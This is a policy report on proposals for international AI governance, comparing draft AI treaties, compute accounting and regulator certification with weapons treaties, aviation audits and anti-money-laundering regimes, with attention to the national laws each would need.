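Canada has proposed a new body, the Technology Stability Board, and Prime Minister Mark Carney has raised the idea with other leaders. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that Canada was working "alongside our partners" on regulation for AI safety and reliability, but BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that he suggested Canada was not taking a leading role. By 3 December he was telling reporters that the world needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

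Little is publicly known about the board's powers or which governments support it. Its clearest backers outside Canada are The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, whose November letter asked EU leaders to endorse it.

The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board's members agree on standards for banks and other financial firms and review one another's progress. The board was not created by a treaty and cannot fine a bank, so it relies on national regulators to turn its standards into rules. A similar board for AI could start work quickly, because no parliament would have to ratify a treaty. In the United States, however, no federal regulator has the power to impose such a board's standards on frontier developers.

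## How nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties rely on national law

Treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons bind states, but private companies handle much of the material that could go into the weapons. For more than fifty years, governments have therefore had to pass national laws to make these treaties work, and many did so late.

### Counting nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept checks, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The checks start with national records. Each state sets up a system to account for the nuclear material on its territory. A fuel plant records what it receives, makes and ships, and reports this to its national authority, which passes any changes to the IAEA every month. The state imposes these duties on a private plant through a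 statute or the plant's licence.

IAEA inspectors then compare the books with the material. They weigh it, take samples, and check seals and cameras. The basic test is a subtraction:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 290 kg, it should hold 510 kg. If inspectors find 509 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. That is less than the 8 kg the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb, and it could be a measurement error or residue in the pipes, but the plant would have to explain it.

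Measurement is a less reliable way to detect missing plutonium at large plants. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year, a measurement error of 1% is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Cameras and seals therefore matter much more there.

### What the accounts missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the treaty and accepted safeguards, but in practice inspectors visited only the places it declared. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre where the IAEA had regularly checked reactor fuel in other buildings and found nothing wrong in the fuel accounts.

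Foreign companies had sold Iraq much of its equipment, often legally, because export laws covered few goods that also had civilian uses. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, agreed to control many of these goods.

The IAEA approved a broader remedy, the Additional Protocol, in 1997. A state that accepts it must also report its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts and its nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, often with a day's notice, and take swabs that may reveal traces of secret enrichment. The state usually needs new legislation, because a company that makes centrifuge parts may never have handled uranium or dealt with a nuclear regulator.

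The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and it changes what inspectors can conclude. According to the IAEA, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in 2024. For 75 of them, the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counts 47 states that had a safeguards agreement but still no Additional Protocol at the end of that year.

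Iran hid nuclear work too, until an exiled opposition group exposed it in 2002. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes what followed. Inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, but the IAEA could not impose penalties, so it reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. A 2015 deal limited the programme and widened inspections. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then gradually stopped complying. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November 2025, five months after military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities but not to the damaged ones.

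### Chemical weapons and private factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. Many of the chemicals it covers have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both mustard gas and some inks. The convention therefore has to cover private factories that have nothing to do with weapons.

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit people and companies from doing anything the Convention forbids states to do, and to pass criminal laws for this purpose (*Article VII National Implementation Measures*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). Each party must also name a National Authority to deal with other parties and with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections.

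Under India's legislation, published by Indian Kanoon, the national authority collects data from industry, checks declarations for accuracy and completeness, coordinates OPCW visits and protects confidential information.

Under the Convention, a factory's obligations depend on how much of a chemical it makes. A company that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, a poison gas with many industrial uses, has to declare it, and above 200 tonnes inspectors may visit. States send these declarations to the OPCW every year. In 2025 the OPCW inspected 200 industrial sites in 39 countries, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Routine inspections can check whether a declared plant is doing what its owner says, but they will not find a plant that is missing from the declarations.

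Many parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took years to pass the laws they had promised, and some still have not. In October 2003 they adopted an action plan to speed this up, which the OPCW's *Report on the Plan of Action* (2005) reviewed. By July 2012, 88 parties (47%) had laws covering all key areas, according to the OPCW. The organisation adopted new criteria in 2013, so later figures are not directly comparable.

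The latest count, in OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), is for 31 July 2025:

| Status of national law | Parties in 2013 | Parties in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers all seven minimum measures | 107 | 130 |
| Covers some of them | 35 | 36 |
| None, or none reported | 47 | 27 |

The seven measures include penalties, controls on chemicals and a National Authority. Since 2013, the number of parties with complete laws has grown by about two a year. At that rate, the remaining 63 would need more than 30 years. Almost every party, 192 in all, has named a National Authority, which is the easiest measure.

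These figures may also be too favorable, because they come mainly from governments' reports about themselves. OPCW staff review legal texts and ask about inconsistencies, but they do not audit each national authority the way aviation auditors check national regulators.

Updating the laws is slow as well. In 2019 the parties added new nerve agents to the list of the most strictly controlled chemicals, and the change took effect in June 2020. Five years later, only 82 parties were known to have included the change in their national law. Another 12 were working on it, and the remaining 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW that they had.

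Syria's violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention had little to do with slow legislation. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and Bashar al-Assad's government then hid part of its arsenal. Inspectors had found 26 problems in Syria's declarations since 2014, and 19 were still unresolved in March 2026. More than 100 sites may have been involved in chemical weapons work.

The cleanup has been difficult even with a cooperative new government. In January 2026 OPCW inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but officials told them the cylinders had been removed a month earlier and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. Syria corrected its declaration in June, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus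 Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026)).

### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. Article IV requires each party to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory, which for most states means passing a law. The Convention has no inspectors and does not require parties to declare their laboratories.

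The Soviet Union was one of the three states that kept the Biological Weapons Convention's official documents, and it broke the treaty from the start. In the 1970s it began running an enormous biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian pharmaceutical work. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a leak but had no right to inspect the site.

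Wasil and colleagues note that defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had gone undetected under the Biological Weapons Convention. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992.

Inspections would have made the programme harder to hide, though they might not have found everything, since a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same fermenters. States negotiated an inspection system in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because inspectors might learn companies' trade secrets.

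Since 2023, a working group has been discussing how to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, according to GCSP's *Operationalizing Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention*. In August 2026, the group was revising a draft final report. A headline listed in CBW Events' *Documents published in August 2026* mentions disagreements over verification and financing.

### Requiring national laws without a treaty

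In October 2003, American and European authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. A Malaysian factory had made the parts for a smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. The company that owned the factory said it had not known what they were for. Malaysia had no comprehensive export control law until 2010.

The case helped persuade the UN Security Council to pass Resolution 1540 in April 2004. The resolution requires every state to prohibit non-state actors, such as terrorists and smugglers, from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure dangerous materials and control their export. The Council acted under the chapter of the UN Charter that lets it bind all UN members, so national parliaments did not have to ratify the resolution.

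Every state had to report on its measures within six months. Two years later, 129 of the 191 UN members had done so, and by 2022, 185 of 193 had. States were slower to pass laws. The Council's committee on the resolution found that about 65 states had legislation prohibiting these activities in 2006, and about 140 in 2011. The committee can ask questions and arrange help, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties.

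The UN Security Council could pass a resolution on AI similar to Resolution 1540. It would bind every country at once, without the ratifications that have delayed the Council of Europe's AI convention. But any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution. All five had reason to fear nuclear terrorism, and Resolution 1540 did not restrict their own weapons. A resolution on frontier AI would mainly restrict companies in the United States and China, which both have vetoes.

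### Late laws and dishonest governments

States usually passed national laws to implement a treaty after signing it, and often after it already bound them. The delay varied widely, even among countries with capable governments.

| Country and agreement | Agreement bound the country from | Main national law |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, biological weapons | 1975 | 1974 |
| United States, biological weapons | 1975 | 1990 |
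| Japan, chemical weapons | 1997 | 1995 |
| United States, chemical weapons | 1997 | 1998 |
| India, chemical weapons | 1997 | 2000 |
| United States, Additional Protocol | 2009 | 2006 |

The United States passed its national law before the Additional Protocol took effect there, which avoided a gap between the two. But passing the law first can also make treaty partners wait. The United States signed the Protocol in 1998, and the agreement did not apply there until more than ten years later.

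A law passed promptly may still be weak. The American law on chemical weapons lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples to foreign laboratories. An AI law with similar exceptions could let a government bar inspectors from the data centres they most want to see.

Governments committed the largest violations, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and the Soviet Union. Better criminal laws would hardly have stopped them, because the officials responsible for enforcement worked for those same governments. Outsiders learned of the Soviet and Iranian programmes largely from defectors and exiles. An AI treaty would probably need to protect people who report violations to foreign inspectors.

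Weak national law did more to help private groups. Members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo built a plant to make sarin and released the gas in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people. Japanese law did not specifically prohibit making sarin. Parliament banned it within weeks, and Japan ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention that September. A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network likewise depended on factories in countries with loose export controls.

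National law may matter more for an AI treaty than it has for nuclear weapons treaties, because private companies build most frontier AI. It would matter much less if governments moved the most dangerous work into secret state projects.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

AI chips resemble nuclear material in some useful ways. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of them in data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the supply chain for chips is even more concentrated than the one for nuclear material. Each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. This is one reason for proposals to create an AI agency modelled on the IAEA.

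A state could account for chips the way it accounts for nuclear material. If a data centre operator starts the year with 100,000 chips, buys 50,000 and sells or scraps 10,000, inspectors should find 140,000. They could check the purchases independently against sales records from chip and memory makers. As with uranium, national law would require the operator to keep the accounts.

The chemical treaty may be the closer model for regulating companies. It covers thousands of private plants with legitimate products, uses the quantities of chemicals they handle to decide which plants inspectors may visit, and requires states to protect confidential information. These features would all be useful for AI. However, a chemical company loses almost nothing if it cannot sell sarin, while a frontier AI developer's most capable model may be both its main product and what a treaty would restrict. The developer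 would then have much more reason to lobby against the national law.

An AI treaty would also need good laws in fewer places at first. Belfield expects governance to focus on the 5 to 10 largest companies, and most of them are in the United States and China. But Khan's choice of Malaysia shows the risk of ignoring other countries. If only those two had strict laws, a developer could rent chips in a country that had none.

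### Where it fails

Counting chips does not show what they have been used for. The same chips can train a dangerous model or serve a harmless chatbot. Centrifuges can also make either reactor fuel or bomb material, but they leave traces of uranium that a swab can pick up years later. A training run leaves mainly digital records, which its owner can delete or falsify. Training compute is also measured less precisely than nuclear material. The EU tolerates a 30% error in training compute, while an error of 1% is already a problem at a large plutonium plant.

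A finished model is even harder to control. If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium, the next stocktaking should show the loss, although measurement error could hide it at a very large plant. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so a stocktaking would not reveal the theft. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could check a developer's security before a theft, but they could not find and count every copy afterwards.

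The compute needed for a given level of AI performance keeps falling, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a simple bomb has barely changed since 1945. At the rate Ho and colleagues cited, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train would take 10^24 FLOP four years later. Belfield accepts that large algorithmic improvements, or training spread across many smaller sites, would weaken the case for controlling compute. A compute threshold for AI would be badly out of date if countries updated it as slowly as they have added the new nerve agents to their laws.

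Nuclear safeguards apply mainly to states without nuclear weapons. An AI treaty could not similarly exempt the United States and China, because they are the two leading AI developers.

The START treaties, under which the United States and Russia limited their nuclear arsenals and inspected each other's, are a better precedent for these two countries. Wasil and colleagues describe the national bodies that made the first treaty's inspections possible. An American agency trained inspectors, sent them to Russia and escorted Russian inspectors around American sites. Even this system depended on both governments' willingness to continue. Russia stopped inspections under the last of the treaties, New START, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine.

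## Certifying national regulators: aviation, money laundering and a proposal for AI

In aviation and finance, international bodies mostly check whether national regulators are supervising companies properly, rather than inspecting the companies directly, as weapons inspectors do with reactors and factories. In 2023 a group of researchers proposed a similar system for AI.

### Auditing aviation regulators

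The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum safety standards for air travel. National authorities apply these standards by licensing pilots, certifying airlines and inspecting aircraft. ICAO has audited these authorities since 1999.

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* explains the method. Auditors use a list of 790 questions, which run from whether the country has an adequate aviation law to whether it resolves the safety problems it identifies. They then calculate a score:

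score = satisfactory answers ÷ questions that apply × 100

A country that satisfies 490 of 700 applicable questions scores 70%.

ICAO cannot ground an airline. It publishes countries' audit scores and, according to its *Safety Audit Results*, tells all its members if an audit raises a "significant safety concern" about a country's oversight. Each government then decides what to do. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how the largest markets use ICAO's standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can bar a country's airlines, including safe ones, if the country's oversight falls short. The EU has related rules, and China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum.

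ICAO raised a significant safety concern about Thailand in 2015. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the FAA downgraded the country later that year. Thailand created a new aviation authority and made its international airlines reapply for their certificates. ICAO withdrew the concern in 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025.

The world average score rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024, and ICAO put it at 69% for 2025. Some countries have improved much faster. Nigeria's score rose from 70.2% to 91.5% in 2026, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). That result came from a validation mission, which checks whether a country has fixed problems auditors already found, so a large rise is easier to achieve than in a fresh audit. In repeat audits between 2014 and 2024, scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fell in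 39, by an average of 15.

Audits are also slow. In 2025 ICAO carried out 20 audits and other activities, made 2,862 findings and closed 985, according to its *USOAP Insight* (2026). At 20 a year, it would need almost ten years to reach every member once. At that pace, an AI regulator's score would be out of date long before its next audit, but an AI body would have far fewer important countries to audit.

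### Reviewing rules on money laundering

The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 without a treaty. Its 40 recommendations for governments include making banks check who their customers are and report suspicious payments. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to them. Reviewers rate each country's laws and, separately, use 11 outcomes to rate how well its system works in practice.

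FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list", and they commit to an action plan with deadlines (FATF, 2026). It also keeps a black list, which in October 2026 contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks other governments to apply extra checks to Myanmar and tougher countermeasures to the other two, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

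Like ICAO, FATF relies on other countries to give its findings force. According to Observer24's *Namibia ranks among Africa’s best on money-laundering controls*, when the EU put Namibia on its own list, banks in the EU had to apply extra checks to transactions involving the country, but this did not block trade or aid. Such checks make business slower and more expensive. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP when FATF grey-lists a country.

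### Better laws than enforcement

Both organisations find that countries are better at passing laws than at enforcing them. The aviation figures below are average scores for 2024. The money-laundering figures, from FATF (2022), are percentages of countries.

| Area | Laws | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation, worldwide | 78% for aviation legislation | 57% for resolving safety problems |
| Aviation, Western and Central Africa | 83% for aviation legislation | 36% for resolving safety problems |
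| Money laundering, overall | 76% have adequate laws | 10% supervise companies effectively |
| Finding out who really owns a company | 52% have adequate laws | 9% are effective |

In Western and Central Africa, the score for legislation rose by 15 points in ten years, while the score for resolving safety problems rose by only 7. FATF complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach to adopting laws and don't focus on results. In 2025 it found that nearly 70% of the jurisdictions it had assessed still had major or structural deficiencies in prosecuting terrorist financing, according to Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*.

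Both organisations have responded. FATF's new round of reviews, which began with Belgium and Malaysia (FATF 2025), puts more weight on results. ICAO has trained more than 110 auditors to recognise safety processes that exist formally but that people do not really use.

### Does listing change behaviour?

Pressure from FATF seems to change laws. The share of countries with adequate laws was 36% in 2012 and had more than doubled by 2022. At least ten countries left the grey list between October 2025 and October 2026. The latest were Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, which had strengthened their rules against financial crime (Prickett, 2026, *Enhanced AML/CFT regimes lift Monaco, Bulgaria, Côte d’Ivoire and the DRC off*). But listing does not always work quickly. FATF kept Vietnam on the list and warned it about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026,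 *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

An effect on crime is much harder to find. *Basel AML Index 2025* (Boguslavska, 2025) scores countries' vulnerability to money laundering from 0 to 10, with 10 the worst. Six countries in sub-Saharan Africa left the grey list in 2025, but the world average moved only from 5.30 to 5.28, a statistically insignificant change. FATF's own ratings make up 35% of the score, so even a larger improvement would be weak evidence that crime had fallen. The index also ranked the Democratic Republic of the Congo among the three riskiest countries less than a year before FATF took it off the grey list, so a country can evidently finish its action plan and still be very vulnerable to money laundering.

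### The proposal for AI

Trager and colleagues would create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify countries' regulation of civilian frontier AI. It would work in five steps:

1. Countries agree on minimum standards. For example, they could require licences for models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Developers would describe a model and its hardware to the regulator before building it. Data centres would turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.
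2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and sets up a regulator. A small country could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for it, but would still have to impose the penalties itself.
3. The IAIO certifies the country if its laws meet the standards and its regulator can reliably enforce them. It does not certify companies or models.
4. Members refuse to import products that rely on AI from an uncertified country. They can also refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to it.
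5. After a transition period, the IAIO could require every certified country to have these trade restrictions in its own law.

In many international agreements, each government would rather leave it to the others to punish a violator, because doing so costs money and strains relations. The last step would address this by making the restrictions apply automatically. A government that wanted to spare a violator would have to change its own law and risk its own certification.

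Certification would also give AI companies a reason to ask for a competent regulator. If the largest markets belonged to the IAIO, companies in a country with weak rules would lose their foreign customers and their supply of chips. This changes the usual argument against regulating AI, in which a government may fear that strict rules will drive its companies abroad.

The design also keeps most company secrets from foreign inspectors, who examine the national regulator and leave it to examine the companies. The United States and China would probably accept this more easily than international inspections of their leading developers. Setting the standards could still reveal secrets, since choosing a good compute threshold may require knowing the latest training methods. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could consider a standard recommended by a leading country without hearing the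 technical reasons for it. Rival countries might not trust such a recommendation.

They also think the trade restrictions would probably be legal under World Trade Organization rules, provided they really reduced the risks from AI.

### A country that fails certification

Suppose a mid-sized country exports $2 billion of AI services a year and has a data centre with 40,000 advanced chips. It copies the standards into its law but gives its AI regulator only six inspectors. IAIO auditors find that the data centre rented its chips to an unlicensed developer for two months, and that the regulator received a complaint but did nothing. The IAIO refuses to certify the country because its enforcement is inadequate, even though its laws are adequate.

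Members then stop exporting chips to the country, and the data centre cannot replace its old chips. The country's AI companies, including those that followed every rule, lose their customers in member states. A foreign carmaker that uses one of their models in its software has to replace the model or lose access to those markets. If members bought three-quarters of the country's AI exports, the country loses $1.5 billion a year. A hundred more inspectors might cost $30 million. The government could hire them, or ask the IAIO to do the monitoring, and then apply again.

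These restrictions might work too slowly to prevent a disaster. The 40,000 chips are still in the data centre, and if they are Nvidia H100s, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten weeks. A government that cared more about the model than about its exports could let the developer finish the run.

### Military AI and the largest markets

The proposal leaves out AI built under a government's direct authority for the military or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues argue that rules for civilian AI should come first because private companies lead the field and because arms control is slow and often fails. By their figures, American companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022 and the US government about $3 billion. They also expect civilian rules to influence military AI, since armed forces depend on civilian technology.

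These are good reasons to start with civilian AI. But a government could move a project outside the IAIO's scope by transferring it to the defence ministry, and still keep the country's certificate. A separate agreement would have to cover military projects.

The IAIO would also have little power over the largest markets. Thailand could hardly ignore Japan and the United States, but the United States might well ignore the IAIO. Most of the leading developers are based there, so if the country were uncertified, members would probably make an exception rather than give up many of the best models.

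FATF has had a similar problem. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States the lowest rating on rules about company ownership, but FATF never put the country on its grey list. Congress enacted an ownership law at the start of 2021. The law's reporting rules took effect in January 2024, and FATF raised the rating that March. A year later the US Treasury exempted American companies from those rules.

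Trager and colleagues accept that the system could unravel if a few key markets left. They suggest that a smaller group of countries could start it and admit others later. The IAIO could also, they suggest, reserve board seats for the states most advanced in AI, as the nuclear agency does for leaders in atomic energy. Ho and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, had already asked how to persuade states to join such a body and whether its standards could keep up with AI.

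The 2023 proposal called for governments to agree on the IAIO's structure within six months of a global summit. More than three years later, the IAIO does not exist, and President Trump has rejected global control of AI. Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board might also depend on national regulators to apply its standards, but Canada has not said that its proposal includes certifying countries or restricting trade.

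### Paper compliance and downloaded models

Trager and colleagues cite as a success the rise in the share of countries with adequate laws against money laundering to 76%, while noting that trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure. They don't mention that the FATF report with this figure also found effective supervision in only 10% of countries. They want the IAIO to judge results as well as laws, but FATF has rated results since 2013 and countries still do badly on them.

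An AI regulator's results would be even harder to judge. An aviation regulator can count accidents, and airlines have their own reasons to avoid them. A country with a poor AI regulator might have no catastrophe for years and then a very large one. Auditors could test the regulator more directly, for example by arranging a harmless undeclared training run and seeing whether the regulator detects it.

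Trade restrictions are least effective against models that anyone can download. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and say that export controls will need to develop further. They also propose that national regulators require developers to protect their models against unauthorised copying.

This could work for companies that sell products openly. A member country could make a software company declare which model it uses and fine it for lying. But customs officers could not stop a criminal from downloading a model to plan a cyberattack. A regulator would have to act before the developer published the model, and only the developer's own country could easily do that. Chinese companies publish many of the most capable downloadable models, so the system would need China as a member.

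## Proposed treaties to limit AI development and how they would be checked

The proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would inspect national regulators and leave them to oversee companies. Other proposals would limit AI training and send international inspectors into data centres. These proposals also depend on national law, since an international inspector normally has no right to search a private building or fine its owner.

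### A halt that depends on test results

Scholefield and colleagues call their treaty "conditional" because training stops only if a model turns out to be too dangerous. Government AI safety institutes would test each model above a compute threshold several times during development, with access to its inner workings. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure the developer paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and would need both the United States and China as members.

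The institutes would also set the compute threshold. The thresholds proposed for international agreements range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. According to Belfield, training GPT-2, a weak OpenAI model from 2019, took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, so the lowest proposed threshold would cover many harmless models.

Each country would need a law that gives its institute access to unfinished models and lets an authority stop a training run. The law would also have to make cloud companies check who their customers are and report how much compute those customers use. Accredited private auditors could inspect a developer's security and management.

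The proposal is unclear about what happens when the tests are inconclusive. It calls for the institutes to be "convinced" that a model is acceptable, but requires a pause only if they determine that it is not. Inconclusive results would probably be common, because the UK's institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. A national law would have to specify what happens in these cases. Requiring a pause unless the institute approves the model is safer, but could amount to a ban because nobody yet knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe.

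The institutes would also have to trust one another, because each might be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. The American institute, for example, would then have to accept the Chinese institute's findings about Chinese models. The proposal includes no rule for who decides if the institutes disagree.

### A ban on large training runs

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They believe that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, so their treaty would ban large training runs even before any test reveals a danger.

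| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The government reports it in advance, with all the training code, and a new international agency can refuse or pause it |
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

People could still use existing models. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a similar plan that would allow this too, but it adds that if someone had already built a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would also have to monitor its use, even on small groups of chips.

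The draft treaty would also require international monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities and register each chip's type and location. Many legislatures could not pass the necessary law that quickly, so they would have to pass it before the treaty took effect. The law would need to cover companies and universities that have never dealt with an AI regulator.

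Even with this low limit, a small group could break the treaty by further training an existing model, without owning enough chips to be on the register. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 unmonitored H100s would reach the reporting threshold in 18 days and the level at which further training is banned in six months. They would need about five years to reach the level at which training a new model is banned.

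The draft treaty would also ban some research, including work that makes frontier models more capable or cheaper to train. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Each country would need an agency to explain the rules to researchers and a statute to punish violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such a ban but leaves open which research the ban should cover. A criminal law would have to specify this, because researchers have to know what is illegal.

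In the United States, a ban on publishing would also face a constitutional challenge on free speech grounds. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

The head of the new agency could change the compute limits immediately in an emergency, and the agency's council would have 30 days to approve the change. This would keep the international limits from becoming outdated, but national law might not change automatically. In 2006 a US appeals court held that later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protects the ozone layer, were not law that American courts could enforce. Congress would probably have to let an American regulator adopt each new limit.

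### Domestic rules first

Belfield would start with national regulation and add international bodies over years or decades. Companies would first have to tell their government about planned frontier training runs. Later they would submit risk assessments, and eventually they might need approval. Data centres would report how customers use their chips, and regulators could block the release of a dangerous model.

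An International AI Agency would then harmonise these rules and monitor compliance, first remotely and later through inspections. A Secure Chips Agreement would stop members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to countries that did not comply. Members would keep a register of these chips, which could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

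Belfield's 2024 plan requires the least of governments at the start, but it builds partly on reporting duties in President Biden's order that no longer apply. He also expects the agency to consist of US allies without China, partly because of mutual suspicion and fears of Chinese espionage. Chinese developers would then face limits on the chips they could buy but no international rules on how they used them.

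### General duties first

A framework convention sets broad duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas think this may be the most workable form for AI, because rival countries could join before agreeing on everything. They fear that otherwise the United States and China might each lead a separate treaty.

At first, the convention might require little new national law. Almost any existing rule could satisfy a duty to "take measures" against catastrophic risk, as with the Council of Europe's AI convention. A later protocol on testing or compute would require specific legislation, but only from countries that joined it.

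Protocols can take effect long after the convention they belong to. The Montreal Protocol took effect only about four months after the ozone convention, but the UN climate convention took effect in 1994, its Kyoto Protocol in 2005 and the Paris Agreement in 2016. To avoid such delays, Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid treaty that sets specific duties from the start wherever states already agree. This would help with catastrophic risk only if states already agreed on duties to limit it. If those duties were left to a later protocol, companies could train several generations of models before any limit applied.

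### How a country could leave

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined earlier weapons and environmental treaties and found that none set criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly cover countries that want to leave early. An AI treaty needs both rules for early withdrawal and criteria for ending, because AI could bring large benefits if developers learned to build it safely.

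Finke recommends an initial treaty term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit, covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. Finke acknowledges that a known end date could lead developers to spend the last year preparing for a race.

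A country could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about four months to build. If a country outside the treaty began to build one, members could leave in time to keep their lead.

The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It* requires 12 months' notice to withdraw, during which the departing country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government that was leaving to build more powerful AI would be very unlikely to cooperate. The draft treaty would allow other members to sabotage or bomb that country's data centres as a last resort, which might deter some governments from joining.

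National law could make it harder for a country to abandon treaty limits on AI suddenly. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress. A future president might leave an AI treaty the same way, but if Congress had passed a separate law against large training runs, that law would normally continue to bind American companies until Congress repealed it.

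### Checking declared data centres

Most verification plans begin with a declaration in which a data centre's operator lists what its chips did. Inspectors then check whether the list accounts for all of the chips' time.

Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and inspectors can confirm what the chips did for all but 300,000 of those hours. At 40% of peak speed, the chips could perform about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP in the unexplained time. That is less than the draft treaty's limit for training a new model but about four times its limit for further training. To rule out a violation of the further-training limit, inspectors would have to account for about 99% of the hours, and the unexplained remainder would still add up from month to month.

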